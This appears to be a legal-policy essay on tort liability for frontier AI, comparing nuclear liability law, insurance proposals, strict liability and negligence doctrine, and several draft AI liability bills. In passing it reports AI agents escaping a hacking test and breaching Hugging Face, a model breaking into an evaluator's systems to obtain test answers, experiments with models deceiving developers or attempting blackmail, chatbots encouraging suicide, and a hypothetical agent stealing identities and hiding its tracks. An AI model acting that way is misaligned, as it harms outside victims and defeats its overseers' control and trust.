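In risk studies by plant owners, the worst-case off-site costs range from $6.05 billion, which the fund would cover, to $56.8 billion. If an accident at the higher figure has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year, the expected uncovered loss is about $800,000 per reactor per year. With a 1 in 5,000 chance, which Dobbins gives as roughly the most pessimistic estimate in such studies, it is about $8 million. If the damage were $500 billion, the same two probabilities would give about $10 million and $97 million. The size of the subsidy therefore depends heavily on the odds of a severe accident, which are hard to estimate because such accidents have almost never happened.

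The calculation also assumes that the owner would otherwise pay for all the damage. A utility with $10 billion of assets could never pay $57 billion, and its victims would do better with the American fund. The cap's benefit to the owner looks smaller when compared with what the owner could have paid.

Burger accepted the trial judge's finding, however, that without the Act Duke Power would probably have been unable to finish and run its plants. Under Shavell's theory, abandoning the plants would have been the right response to the expected cost of accidents, but Congress set out to prevent it. Congress may have been right, because the companies could not charge for every benefit of nuclear power, including lower carbon emissions. Insurers may also have refused cover because they could not estimate the risk, not because it was high. But Dobbins argues that the Act's protection weakens the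 incentive to replace older, riskier reactors.

### The same bargain for AI developers

The nuclear law removed the need to prove fault, limited what victims could collect and relied on licensing to control the probability of an accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same two liability rules for frontier AI and expects insurers to help control the probability of an accident. Developers would bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, a link to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.

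Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, not from a business using its model. Trout argues that the developer is usually the party best able to prevent the harm, particularly as models become more autonomous and their users understand them less. Exclusive liability also keeps premiums down by reducing litigation and the number of policies that one disaster could trigger. But businesses would have less reason to be careful about, for example, giving a model control of a power grid.

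Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout's reasons include the judgment-proof problem and the winner's curse, which here means that the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurance premium makes even an optimistic developer pay now for a vague future loss.

He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators, and the nuclear record supports this. Nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers to inspect plants. One of them, a mutual company owned by the plant owners, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Plant owners have good reason to support this policing because they would share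 the cost of each other's accidents.

Trout argues that a legal cap on liability would make a developer more careful if it were set well above the developer's wealth, with compulsory insurance up to that level, because bankruptcy already caps liability at a lower amount. This is his answer to the obvious objection that a cap makes developers careless about harm above it. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would produce more care, and thinks developers would simply do less.

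That last concession matters because strict liability is partly meant to reduce dangerous activity. Trout replies that frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, so higher premiums could discourage too much AI development. Congress accepted the same argument for nuclear power. For AI, the argument depends on the benefits being as large as Trout hopes.

AI developers would also find it harder to raise the money. The nuclear fund reaches $16.3 billion because 95 reactors share the cost. If six frontier developers had to raise $200 billion between them, each would owe about $33 billion, perhaps just after a disaster had driven away their customers and investors. After nearly seventy years of experience with nuclear power, private insurers cover only $500 million per site, and they have far less experience with AI. Trout relies on a separate government scheme to cover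 the risks that no insurer would accept.

Kierans and colleagues make the more basic objection that a cap on liability does not limit the risk of harm. The NRC limits that risk for nuclear power, because nobody can run a commercial reactor without its licence. An American developer needs no comparable licence to train or release a frontier model. Trout agrees that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, and that a cap could encourage developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. A developer that did not want the cap could stay outside the scheme, which no nuclear operator can do.

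## Whether courts could treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous

Congress wrote special liability rules for nuclear accidents while the nuclear industry was still new. It has passed nothing comparable for frontier AI, so people harmed by an AI model have to rely on general tort law. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

Many of the first lawsuits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged someone to commit suicide or to kill a relative. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot is a product, so the claim could proceed under products liability, a separate body of law on defective goods that is strict in some respects. The parties later agreed to settle.

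Calling AI development abnormally dangerous would be a bigger step. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, predicted in July that somebody would eventually try the argument in court, perhaps over a data breach, though he did not think it was certain to win. A judge who heard it would probably start from the 1977 or the 2010 Restatement, and would ask what risk remains despite reasonable care and whether the activity is in common usage. The activity could be training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to other people, and the argument for strict liability is stronger for some of these than for others.

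### What risk is left after reasonable care

Porcaro starts from developers' own reports that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems. The safeguards can't be perfect, because a model accepts almost any input and does not always respond to the same input in the same way. Some danger to digital infrastructure therefore remains however careful the developer is. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. The tiger is the closer comparison in one respect, since a blaster understands dynamite far better than a developer understands its model.

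Every activity leaves some danger, so remaining danger alone doesn't make an activity abnormally dangerous. In a 1984 case about gas pipes, Washington's highest court asked whether care could reduce the risk until it was no longer high. For AI, there is better evidence about how bad an accident could be than about how likely one is. Ramakrishnan cites a June 2026 report in which OpenAI said one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Sixteen months earlier, the company had said its models were close to that point. Yet as far as the public record shows, nobody has carried out a successful biological attack with a model's help.

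Courts can find an activity abnormally dangerous without putting a figure on its risk. Under the comments to the 1977 Restatement, a slight chance is enough if the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion, and this is probably the best argument for including frontier AI. But the harm from a nuclear explosion is well established, while experts disagree about whether an AI model could cause a comparable disaster. In some experiments, models have deceived their developers or attempted blackmail, but researchers dispute how much those experiments prove. A cautious judge might wait for better evidence, which would probably come only after an accident.

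Another problem with the 2010 wording is that it requires a judge to assume that everyone involved is taking reasonable care. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is not, so the test, read literally, leaves out most deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers that developers have publicly promised to guard against. It would still cover harm that a model causes by acting in ways nobody wanted. A judge using the 1977 factors has more freedom and might count other people's misconduct as part of the risk, as Justice Hale did with gasoline trucks, but would also have to weigh AI's value to the community.

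In *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, Abungu thought it very unlikely that training and releasing advanced AI would meet the legal definition, and claimed even Weil accepted this. Weil denied it and said the dispute would be about whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. Abungu also observed that supporters of strict liability often compare AI with earlier technologies, including trains, cars, nuclear power and hazardous chemicals. Some of these comparisons give them little support in the United States, where courts do not hold careful drivers strictly liable. In the acrylonitrile case, Judge Posner also refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable for a leak.

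### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test of their hacking ability and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also breached several other services. Ramakrishnan calls it the first known case of a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) escaping from a frontier AI company and causing mischief outside it. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

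Porcaro calls this a "perfect example" of an ultrahazardous activity, but he also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the breach is mainly evidence of carelessness, like the badly maintained outlet on the tank car of acrylonitrile. It does not show how often such breaches would happen if every developer took reasonable care.

It does make the danger foreseeable. After July 2026, no developer could plausibly claim that it had never considered that a model might escape from a test. Some evidence also suggests that the tendency is not limited to OpenAI's testing. Porcaro mentions an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model tried to break into the institute's own infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible test. Good precautions may stop such attempts from succeeding, but that would not explain why models keep making them.

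A developer might still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular way a model caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, rejects this defence for negligence claims, arguing that excusing a developer because the chain of events was new or obscure misplaces responsibility. The argument carries over to strict liability fairly easily, because Lord Goff required a defendant to foresee the kind of damage, not the escape that led to it.

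The kind of damage is a harder problem for Hugging Face. The 2010 test concerns physical harm, and Porcaro says that, as far as anyone had reported, the hackers took only the answers to a hacking benchmark. He accepts that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not financial loss or data theft, but thinks they might extend the doctrine to cyberattacks that could also hurt people, such as one that shut down a hospital's systems and killed a patient.

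Even then, the claim could fail for the same reason as the mink rancher's. If a judge had classified a model as abnormally dangerous because it could help somebody make a pathogen, a death caused by hacking would not be the kind of harm that led to the classification. The plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that the risk of hacking was a separate reason for the classification.

### Common usage

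Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, at least while they require so much computing power. Ramakrishnan thinks this will change as more developers, including some outside the United States, become able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model, and that freely available Chinese models would do so within a year and a half.

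This argument is weaker than it seems. Washington's highest court considered crop-dusting aircraft too few to make crop dusting common, and even fifty companies training frontier models would be far fewer than those aircraft. Many construction firms use explosives, but courts have never held that this makes blasting common.

AI is more likely to become common through the number of people who use it. In the gas pipe case, the same Washington court found a single utility's pipes common because so many people used gas at home. A judge who reasoned that way could find that providing AI models is already common, even if few companies train them. The result would depend largely on whether the judge described the activity as training a frontier model or as supplying a service that much of the public uses.

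The condition that an activity not be in common use would be easiest to meet for a company's internal work, because few organisations have an unreleased frontier model to run and the public doesn't use it. If millions of people downloaded a model and ran it themselves, that use might be as ordinary as driving, and they would escape strict liability even if the developer did not.

### Who is carrying on the activity

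American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. A quarry whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that sold it the dynamite ordinarily is not. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in improper use. The 2010 Restatement's comments apply the same reasoning to guns, treating the misuse, not the sale, as the dangerous activity. In 2013, North Carolina's highest court held that owning a legal but dangerous thing does not make the owner automatically liable when somebody else commits a crime with it.

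These rulings are a serious obstacle to strict liability for releasing a model, but they don't protect a developer that runs the model itself. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was in the position of the blaster, not the dynamite seller. Victims of internal use also have the fewest alternative claims. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability applies to commercial sale or distribution, so it doesn't cover a model that escapes from the company that made it.

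Release is harder to classify because it takes more than one form. A developer can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers send it requests. The developer then looks more like a contractor who sets off explosives where customers direct than like a dynamite seller. Porcaro would make the company hosting the model and the customer using it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and alter. That developer looks much more like a seller. If courts applied this distinction mechanically, they would treat developers more leniently for the form of release that leaves them with less control.

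Developers also pass models to others who alter them. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly trains a copy of a model further to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to receive a wrong diagnosis. He finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. Courts have similarly protected makers of non-defective components, partly because those makers could not insure against every product that might contain one. A general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a valve or a bolt.

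### Whether a capability can be abnormally dangerous

Courts could limit the rule to a model's most dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan associates this approach with Weil and with Renee Henson, another legal scholar who defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI. Under this approach, releasing a model that can design a new pathogen without human help would count as abnormally dangerous, but releasing one that sends emails very efficiently would not, even if a criminal used it to spread malware.

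Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw a clear line between AI abilities that are abnormally dangerous and those that are not. Suppose a model can carry out a long cyberattack on power or water companies by itself, potentially killing thousands of people. If that ability is abnormally dangerous, a court must also decide about a model that finds weaknesses in complicated software, and then about one that finds them in simple software. In his view, the only sensible difference between these abilities is how much risk they create, and a court can consider that directly under negligence.

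Courts have drawn lines between ordinary and abnormally dangerous versions of an activity before. Washington's highest court imposed strict liability for hauling thousands of gallons of gasoline on a highway, but motorists are not considered strictly liable for the gasoline in their tanks. The court did not say how many gallons make the difference, which left later judges to work it out. Drawing such a line for frontier AI would take more work, because its abilities change every few months and judges understand them less well than they understand gasoline.

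Ramakrishnan is right that a judge would look at similar facts under negligence and strict liability, but the facts serve different purposes. Under negligence, a developer that had good reason to release the model and took proper precautions owes nothing. Under strict liability, the judge considers the danger only to decide whether the model is abnormally dangerous. If it is, the developer pays for the harm however good its reasons for releasing it were.

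The narrow rule would also leave most injuries to negligence and products liability law. If a chatbot talked a teenager into suicide, for example, the rule would not apply, because the chatbot would not have used an ability that could cause a catastrophe. His family would have to sue under negligence or products liability, whatever courts decided about AI and pathogens.

### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

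Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability would apply even if a legislature removed the doctrinal obstacles. He draws on the legal scholar Keith Hylton, who argued in 2008 that the choice between negligence and strict liability should depend partly on an activity's benefits to other people. Under strict liability, a business pays for all the harm it causes but cannot charge for all the benefits it provides. A general strict liability rule, covering every injury that a model helps to cause, produces some odd results.

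In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. In another, a medical model suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. Ramakrishnan would accept liability without proof of fault if the model had made up plainly false information. But a developer that had to pay for every reasonable mistake might withdraw a tool that helps doctors diagnose many other patients correctly.

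Strict liability can lead a developer to withhold answers that do more good than harm. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Every thousand answers earn the developer $100 and are worth another $900 to the people who ask, but occasionally someone uses an answer to harm himself, and the expected harm is $300 per thousand answers. The answers do $700 more good than harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $200 on them and would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would keep answering if it expected a court to find the answers justified.

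An old reply is that a business that can't pay for the damage it causes should close. An English court took this view of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan answers that real markets don't work so neatly, and that the cost of liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market or reduced their production. Strict liability could also push a developer out of particular markets without closing it. For example, a developer might prefer to sell only to businesses because some people who use consumer chatbots are mentally ill.

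Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the outside benefits. Weil proposes the same for AI, with grants, tax credits and prizes for development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan replies that such a subsidy would have to be extremely precise. A fixed grant of $1 billion would not persuade the developer to answer the medicine questions, because it would still lose $200 on every thousand answers. The developer would need a payment of more than $200 for each thousand. Legislators are unlikely to pass a scheme with separate payments for medicine questions, programming lessons and everything else a model does, and nobody would know how to set the amounts.

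This is a strong reply to subsidies, but negligence needs some of the same information. A jury deciding whether the developer should have answered has to compare the answer's benefits with its dangers. Juries have to do this only when somebody is hurt, which is much less work, but they see the family of the person who died and not the people whom the answers helped. Ramakrishnan recognises this problem and would have judges dismiss many such claims early, as they do when they rule that a car dealer has no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence.

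The objection is also much weaker against the narrow rule. Teaching programming, suggesting diagnoses and answering questions about medicine are not abnormally dangerous abilities, so the narrow rule would not discourage them. On Shavell's reasoning, strict liability comes closer to the ideal charge than negligence when the outside benefits are less than half the expected harm. The outside benefits of detailed help with making a pathogen may well fall below that threshold.

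Hacking ability is the difficult case, because a model that finds weaknesses for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. Ramakrishnan argues that once many such models exist, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, and that a rule that ignores this benefit will look worse as the models spread. He concedes that nobody yet knows which side AI will help more. If it helps attackers more, his objection to strict liability for hacking ability is much weaker.

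### Whether releasing a model can be careless

Supporters of strict liability say that only their rule can fill a gap in negligence law. Weil makes this point about unpredictable failures, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes from a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. In Weil's view, a developer that was careful in every other way cannot be negligent just for going ahead.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless, relying partly on the Pennsylvania drug case. The judges there described a drug company's duty as a continuum that starts with warning patients, moves to stronger warnings as the known risks grow, and ends with taking the drug off the market. An AI developer could owe a similar duty, with holding a model back as the last precaution available.

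Some authority also supports Weil. Under the comments to the 2010 Restatement, when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to make a product, a court may consider wider social concerns and rule that the maker owed no duty. Ramakrishnan thinks judges do this mainly where society already tolerates the risk, as it does with unnecessary car journeys. He sees no such tolerance for releasing a potentially dangerous AI model on the ground that its behaviour was impossible to predict. A jury probably wouldn't make the economists' distinction between how carefully someone acts and whether he should act at all. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, without making that distinction.

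He also looked for an AI developer that had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's misaligned behaviour, and found none. Each developer had instead said that it took reasonable precautions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a developer whose chatbot encouraged a suicide has little to gain from telling a jury that it released something it could not control, and might face punitive damages for doing so. The defence would be more attractive after a failure that had surprised the whole field.

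Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about what courts can do. But if reasonable care includes holding back a model that is too dangerous, careful developers will not release such models, and less risk will remain after reasonable care. That makes it harder to show that releasing models is abnormally dangerous under the 2010 test.

The remaining cases would be releases that a jury would find justified because their benefits exceed their risks, but that still leave a serious danger, as careful blasting does. Fletcher and Keating would say that the people who bear that danger for everyone else's benefit should not also have to pay for the accidents. Ramakrishnan would say that these are the releases a court should be most reluctant to discourage.

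### Letting the malfunction prove the case

Even if negligence covers the right cases, a victim still has to prove what went wrong inside a company that understands its technology far better than she does. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but change how a victim can prove it. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, she could take her case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In one of his examples, a chatbot confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her. A lawsuit against OpenAI makes similar allegations.

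Courts already do something like this under *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The older version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is a poor fit for a chatbot that someone else is using. Ramakrishnan would build on a newer version, which requires only that such accidents usually result from the negligence of people in the defendant's position. In a stronger form of his rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

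The rule needs a definition of malfunction. He suggests that a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Courts could instead judge the model against society's clear expectations about safety or the developer's own intentions for how it should behave.

The last of these definitions could backfire. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, discusses a similar definition in products liability, under which a product malfunctions if it departs from its maker's intended design. Developers write their safety goals as outcomes, such as filtering out harmful content, so any harmful content that gets through is a departure from what they intended, even if they designed the filter well and could not have avoided the failure. A developer that tries to prevent more dangers therefore becomes strictly liable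 for more failures, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his solution may influence the courts. He would judge whether a product malfunctioned by what consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so a harm would not count as a malfunction merely because it occurred. This test makes sense for someone who chose to use a chatbot, but a warning to users does nothing for those who never used it, such as Hugging Face, which did not agree to anything. Ramakrishnan prefers the expectations of society as a whole, partly because a model can also hurt people who are not consumers.

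His rule also has the practical advantage that victims can rely on the malfunction itself, so they need expert witnesses less. An injured person may struggle to find an expert who understands frontier models and is willing to testify against the companies that build them. Many independent testers used to work for those companies and may still own shares in them, and they need the companies' permission to examine new models.

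An injured plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and Weil sees this as another reason for strict liability. Under negligence, she must show that the model hurt her, that the developer tested it too little, and that proper testing would have prevented the injury. The last is difficult to show when nobody can trace how a model arrives at its behaviour. Under strict liability, she would need to prove only that the model caused the harm.

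Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed this requirement for victims who have strong evidence of carelessness. In a 1962 case, a sailor had not been seen for more than five hours when his captain learned he was missing, and the captain did not turn back to search. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, but a federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote more generally in 1998 that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

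Strict liability might even make causation harder to prove in some cases, because judges who see no evidence of carelessness might be less willing to give victims the benefit of the doubt about what caused the harm. Strict liability could also affect how developers release their models. A developer can have records of what a criminal did with a model on its own computers, but if he used a downloaded copy, victims may never learn which model it was. Publishing the weights therefore makes a developer less likely to have to pay damages under either strict liability or negligence, but under negligence it also risks a finding that publication was careless.

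The malfunction rule would solve only part of Hugging Face's problem. Breaking into a company's computers would be a crime if a person did it, so the agents plainly malfunctioned, and Hugging Face could reach a jury without proving anything about OpenAI's testing. But American negligence law does not generally cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty, borrowed from the federal law against computer hacking, to take reasonable care not to release or lose control of an agent that breaks into other people's systems. Hugging Face could recover its investigation costs from OpenAI in negligence only if courts accepted both this duty and the malfunction rule.

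## Draft laws that would make AI developers strictly liable

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill that has no force until a state legislature passes it. The bill would let a legislature, instead of a judge, decide that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Most state legislatures had already finished their 2026 sessions when it came out.

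The Future of Life Institute argues that requiring proof of carelessness is an "impossible burden" when the company that built a model holds all the evidence about its design and testing. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to small firms that cannot test or fix the model.

### Which companies the ARCH Act covers

A state that passed the Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges would no longer have to weigh the risk that remains after reasonable care or ask whether AI is in common usage, so the activity would keep that classification even as it became more common. Because the declaration includes development, it would also cover a model that escaped from an internal test.

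To count as a frontier developer, a company must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The drafters put the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The company must also develop, maintain or control a model that can work in at least two domains, such as language and planning, and can cause a catastrophe.

The institute's summary describes the 10²⁶ figure as a test of the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. A company that had once trained a model above that threshold would therefore be strictly liable for a catastrophe caused by one of its smaller models, if the smaller model was capable enough. A company that had trained only smaller models would fall outside the Act even if one of them caused thousands of deaths. This gap would grow if developers learned to produce the same abilities with less computing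 power.

### How much harm counts

The Act applies to four kinds of catastrophic harm:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

These thresholds depend on the harm that happened, not on how likely it was. A developer that ran a 1 in 10 risk of killing a thousand people for a year without an accident would owe nothing, while a developer whose model killed a hundred people in a one in a billion accident would owe full damages. The limit for American rocket operators instead applies to expected casualties, before the launch. The Act also removes the stage at which a court would have considered probability, because the legislature has already classified the activity. The definition of a frontier model does depend on what the model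 could do, but a model that has caused a catastrophe is clearly capable of causing one.

Basing strict liability on the amount of harm avoids one of Ramakrishnan's objections, that nobody can draw a clear line between dangerous AI abilities and ordinary ones. It also answers much of his worry about useful tools, because a developer whose medical model suggests one plausible but wrong diagnosis would owe nothing under the Act.

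The drawback is a sharp cutoff. If a model kills 99 people, their families have to rely on negligence or products liability, but if it kills 100, every family can claim without proving fault. Deaths and injuries from separate events also count together if one developer's models cause them within twelve months. If conversations with a company's chatbots led a hundred people to kill themselves in a year, each family could use the Act, though it would probably have to show that the models caused the other deaths too.

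The infrastructure category has no numerical threshold, so it is the most open to dispute. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified under any of the four categories.

The bill's enforcement clause is unclear. It gives a claim to anyone who suffers catastrophic harm "from a violation" of the strict liability section, but that section prohibits nothing, and one threshold for catastrophic harm is a hundred deaths, which no single person can suffer. A court would probably allow a suit by anyone hurt in a catastrophe that met a threshold. The powers of the state's attorney general are harder to predict, because the Act allows injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation without defining a violation. An injunction would be the only way to use the Act before a disaster.

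### Who pays under the ARCH Act

Because developers often build on each other's models, the Act makes all the frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain can include the company that trained the original model, one that substantially improved it and one that published its weights.

Suppose a disaster does $20 billion of harm, and a court attributes three-quarters of it to a developer with $5 billion and the rest to one with $100 billion. Victims can collect the whole $20 billion from the richer developer. That developer can then claim $15 billion from the poorer one but will get at most $5 billion, so it pays at least $15 billion instead of its $5 billion share. This would give rich developers a good reason to be careful about whose models they build on.

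Under the Act, a company that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. The Act puts no such limits on liability for a model that the developer keeps on its own computers. If courts read the five-year rule as the limit of liability for published weights, the Act would be more lenient toward companies that publish weights, even though publication cannot be undone. The drafters might reply that it is unfair to hold a company liable forever for copies it cannot recall.

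Businesses that use or resell a model, cloud providers, ordinary users, suppliers of tools and accredited universities are exempt from strict liability, unless they share managers with the developer in a way that gives them control over its models. In Ramakrishnan's example of the university that carelessly retrains a model, the original developer would be strictly liable if a catastrophe followed, while the university could be sued only under existing law. The exemption makes sense for a startup that cannot inspect the model it rents. It is less convincing for an electricity company that carelessly gives a model control of its grid, although victims could still sue that company for negligence.

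### Nothing to make sure victims are paid

The Act does not require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital, and it creates no shared fund like the one for nuclear accidents. It sets no cap on damages, but a developer's own wealth would limit what it could pay.

Two clauses make it slightly easier for victims to collect damages. Joint liability lets them recover from a richer developer in the chain, if there is one. The definition of a developer also includes a parent company that manages the lab's day-to-day work, though passive investors owe nothing. A rich parent therefore could not always leave a poor subsidiary to pay the damages.

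The Act might make insurance harder to get. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The drafters had in mind customers who sign one-sided contracts, but an insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify and defend. A court would probably read the clause narrowly, but insurers might not want to risk it. A legislature could fix this with one sentence.

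### Suing over a defective product

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill based on product liability law. It would make a developer strictly liable for harm from a model that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". Victims could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product.

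Strict liability under the AI LEAD Act is narrower than strict liability for blasting, because the victim has to prove a defect. Someone claiming that a design was careless would ordinarily have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which a person harmed by blasting never has to do. But the AI LEAD Act covers a single injury, including financial loss and emotional distress, whereas the ARCH Act requires a catastrophe. The AI LEAD Act is poorly suited to an AI system that escapes during testing, since it judges the design at the time of sale or distribution.

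The two bills differ on who bears the loss when a developer cannot pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deployed the model can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Victims then have someone else to sue, but the business may have done nothing wrong and may have far less money than the developer had. The ARCH Act protects that business, so the victims bear the loss.

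Hawley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, so they should be able to sue the maker of an AI model. Opponents include the libertarian magazine Reason, whose *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review raised the narrower concern that people could sue over harm that happened before the bill became law.

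At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it passed, states could keep their own stronger protections, which might include an ARCH Act.

The Future of Life Institute also has a model bill for defective AI, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would require developers to keep records of their safety tests for six years, and if a developer failed to produce them, a court could presume they were unfavorable to the developer. This would give developers less reason to avoid creating evidence, though they could still run fewer tests.

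New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would go further for chatbot users. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, a provider would be liable for any injury a user suffered from using its chatbot, no matter how careful the provider had been. The bill has no catastrophe threshold, but it protects only users, so it would not cover the victims of a pathogen that someone else designed with a chatbot's help. A committee approved the bill on 19 October and sent it to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Neither house had passed it when the article was published.

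In Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, a lawyer warns that the New Jersey bill's strict liability and fixed damages of $5,000 per violation could together cost providers millions of dollars in a single lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports the bill and helped write the model bill it is based on.

### Blaming the model

California has enacted a much smaller change. Since January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI model cannot defend itself by arguing that the model caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cites an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice about a fare. The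 tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

The state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how the AI had behaved. Legislators then amended the bill. Under the final text, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

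The law therefore does not impose strict liability. A victim still has to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, which is close to the defence the law removed. The ARCH Act leaves less room for that argument because it also rules out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make AI developers strictly liable for some harms that users could not have foreseen. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so the user could not have known. To recover damages from the developer under the bill, a victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and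 that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it.

Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and it is unclear whether an AI model knows or intends anything. The bill would therefore presume that the model had whatever state of mind a jury would infer from the same behaviour in a human, though the developer could dispute the presumption.

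Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, criticised the bill because he feared that differing state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers, and that judges lacked the expertise to apply them. Weil replies that strict liability sets no specific requirements for companies to comply with, so they have the same incentive in every state to make a model safe enough to justify the cost of the harm. He also argues that legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it. The bill was still a proposal when Weil defended it in June 2025.

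### Bills that would block or replace state liability

Some legislators want to protect developers from liability for catastrophes. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would shield a developer that publishes detailed safety plans from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill's threshold of harm is nearly the same as the ARCH Act's, but a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for harm above it.

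OpenAI supported the bill because it wanted consistent safety rules across the states, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The state Senate had until 15 May 2026 to vote on the bill.

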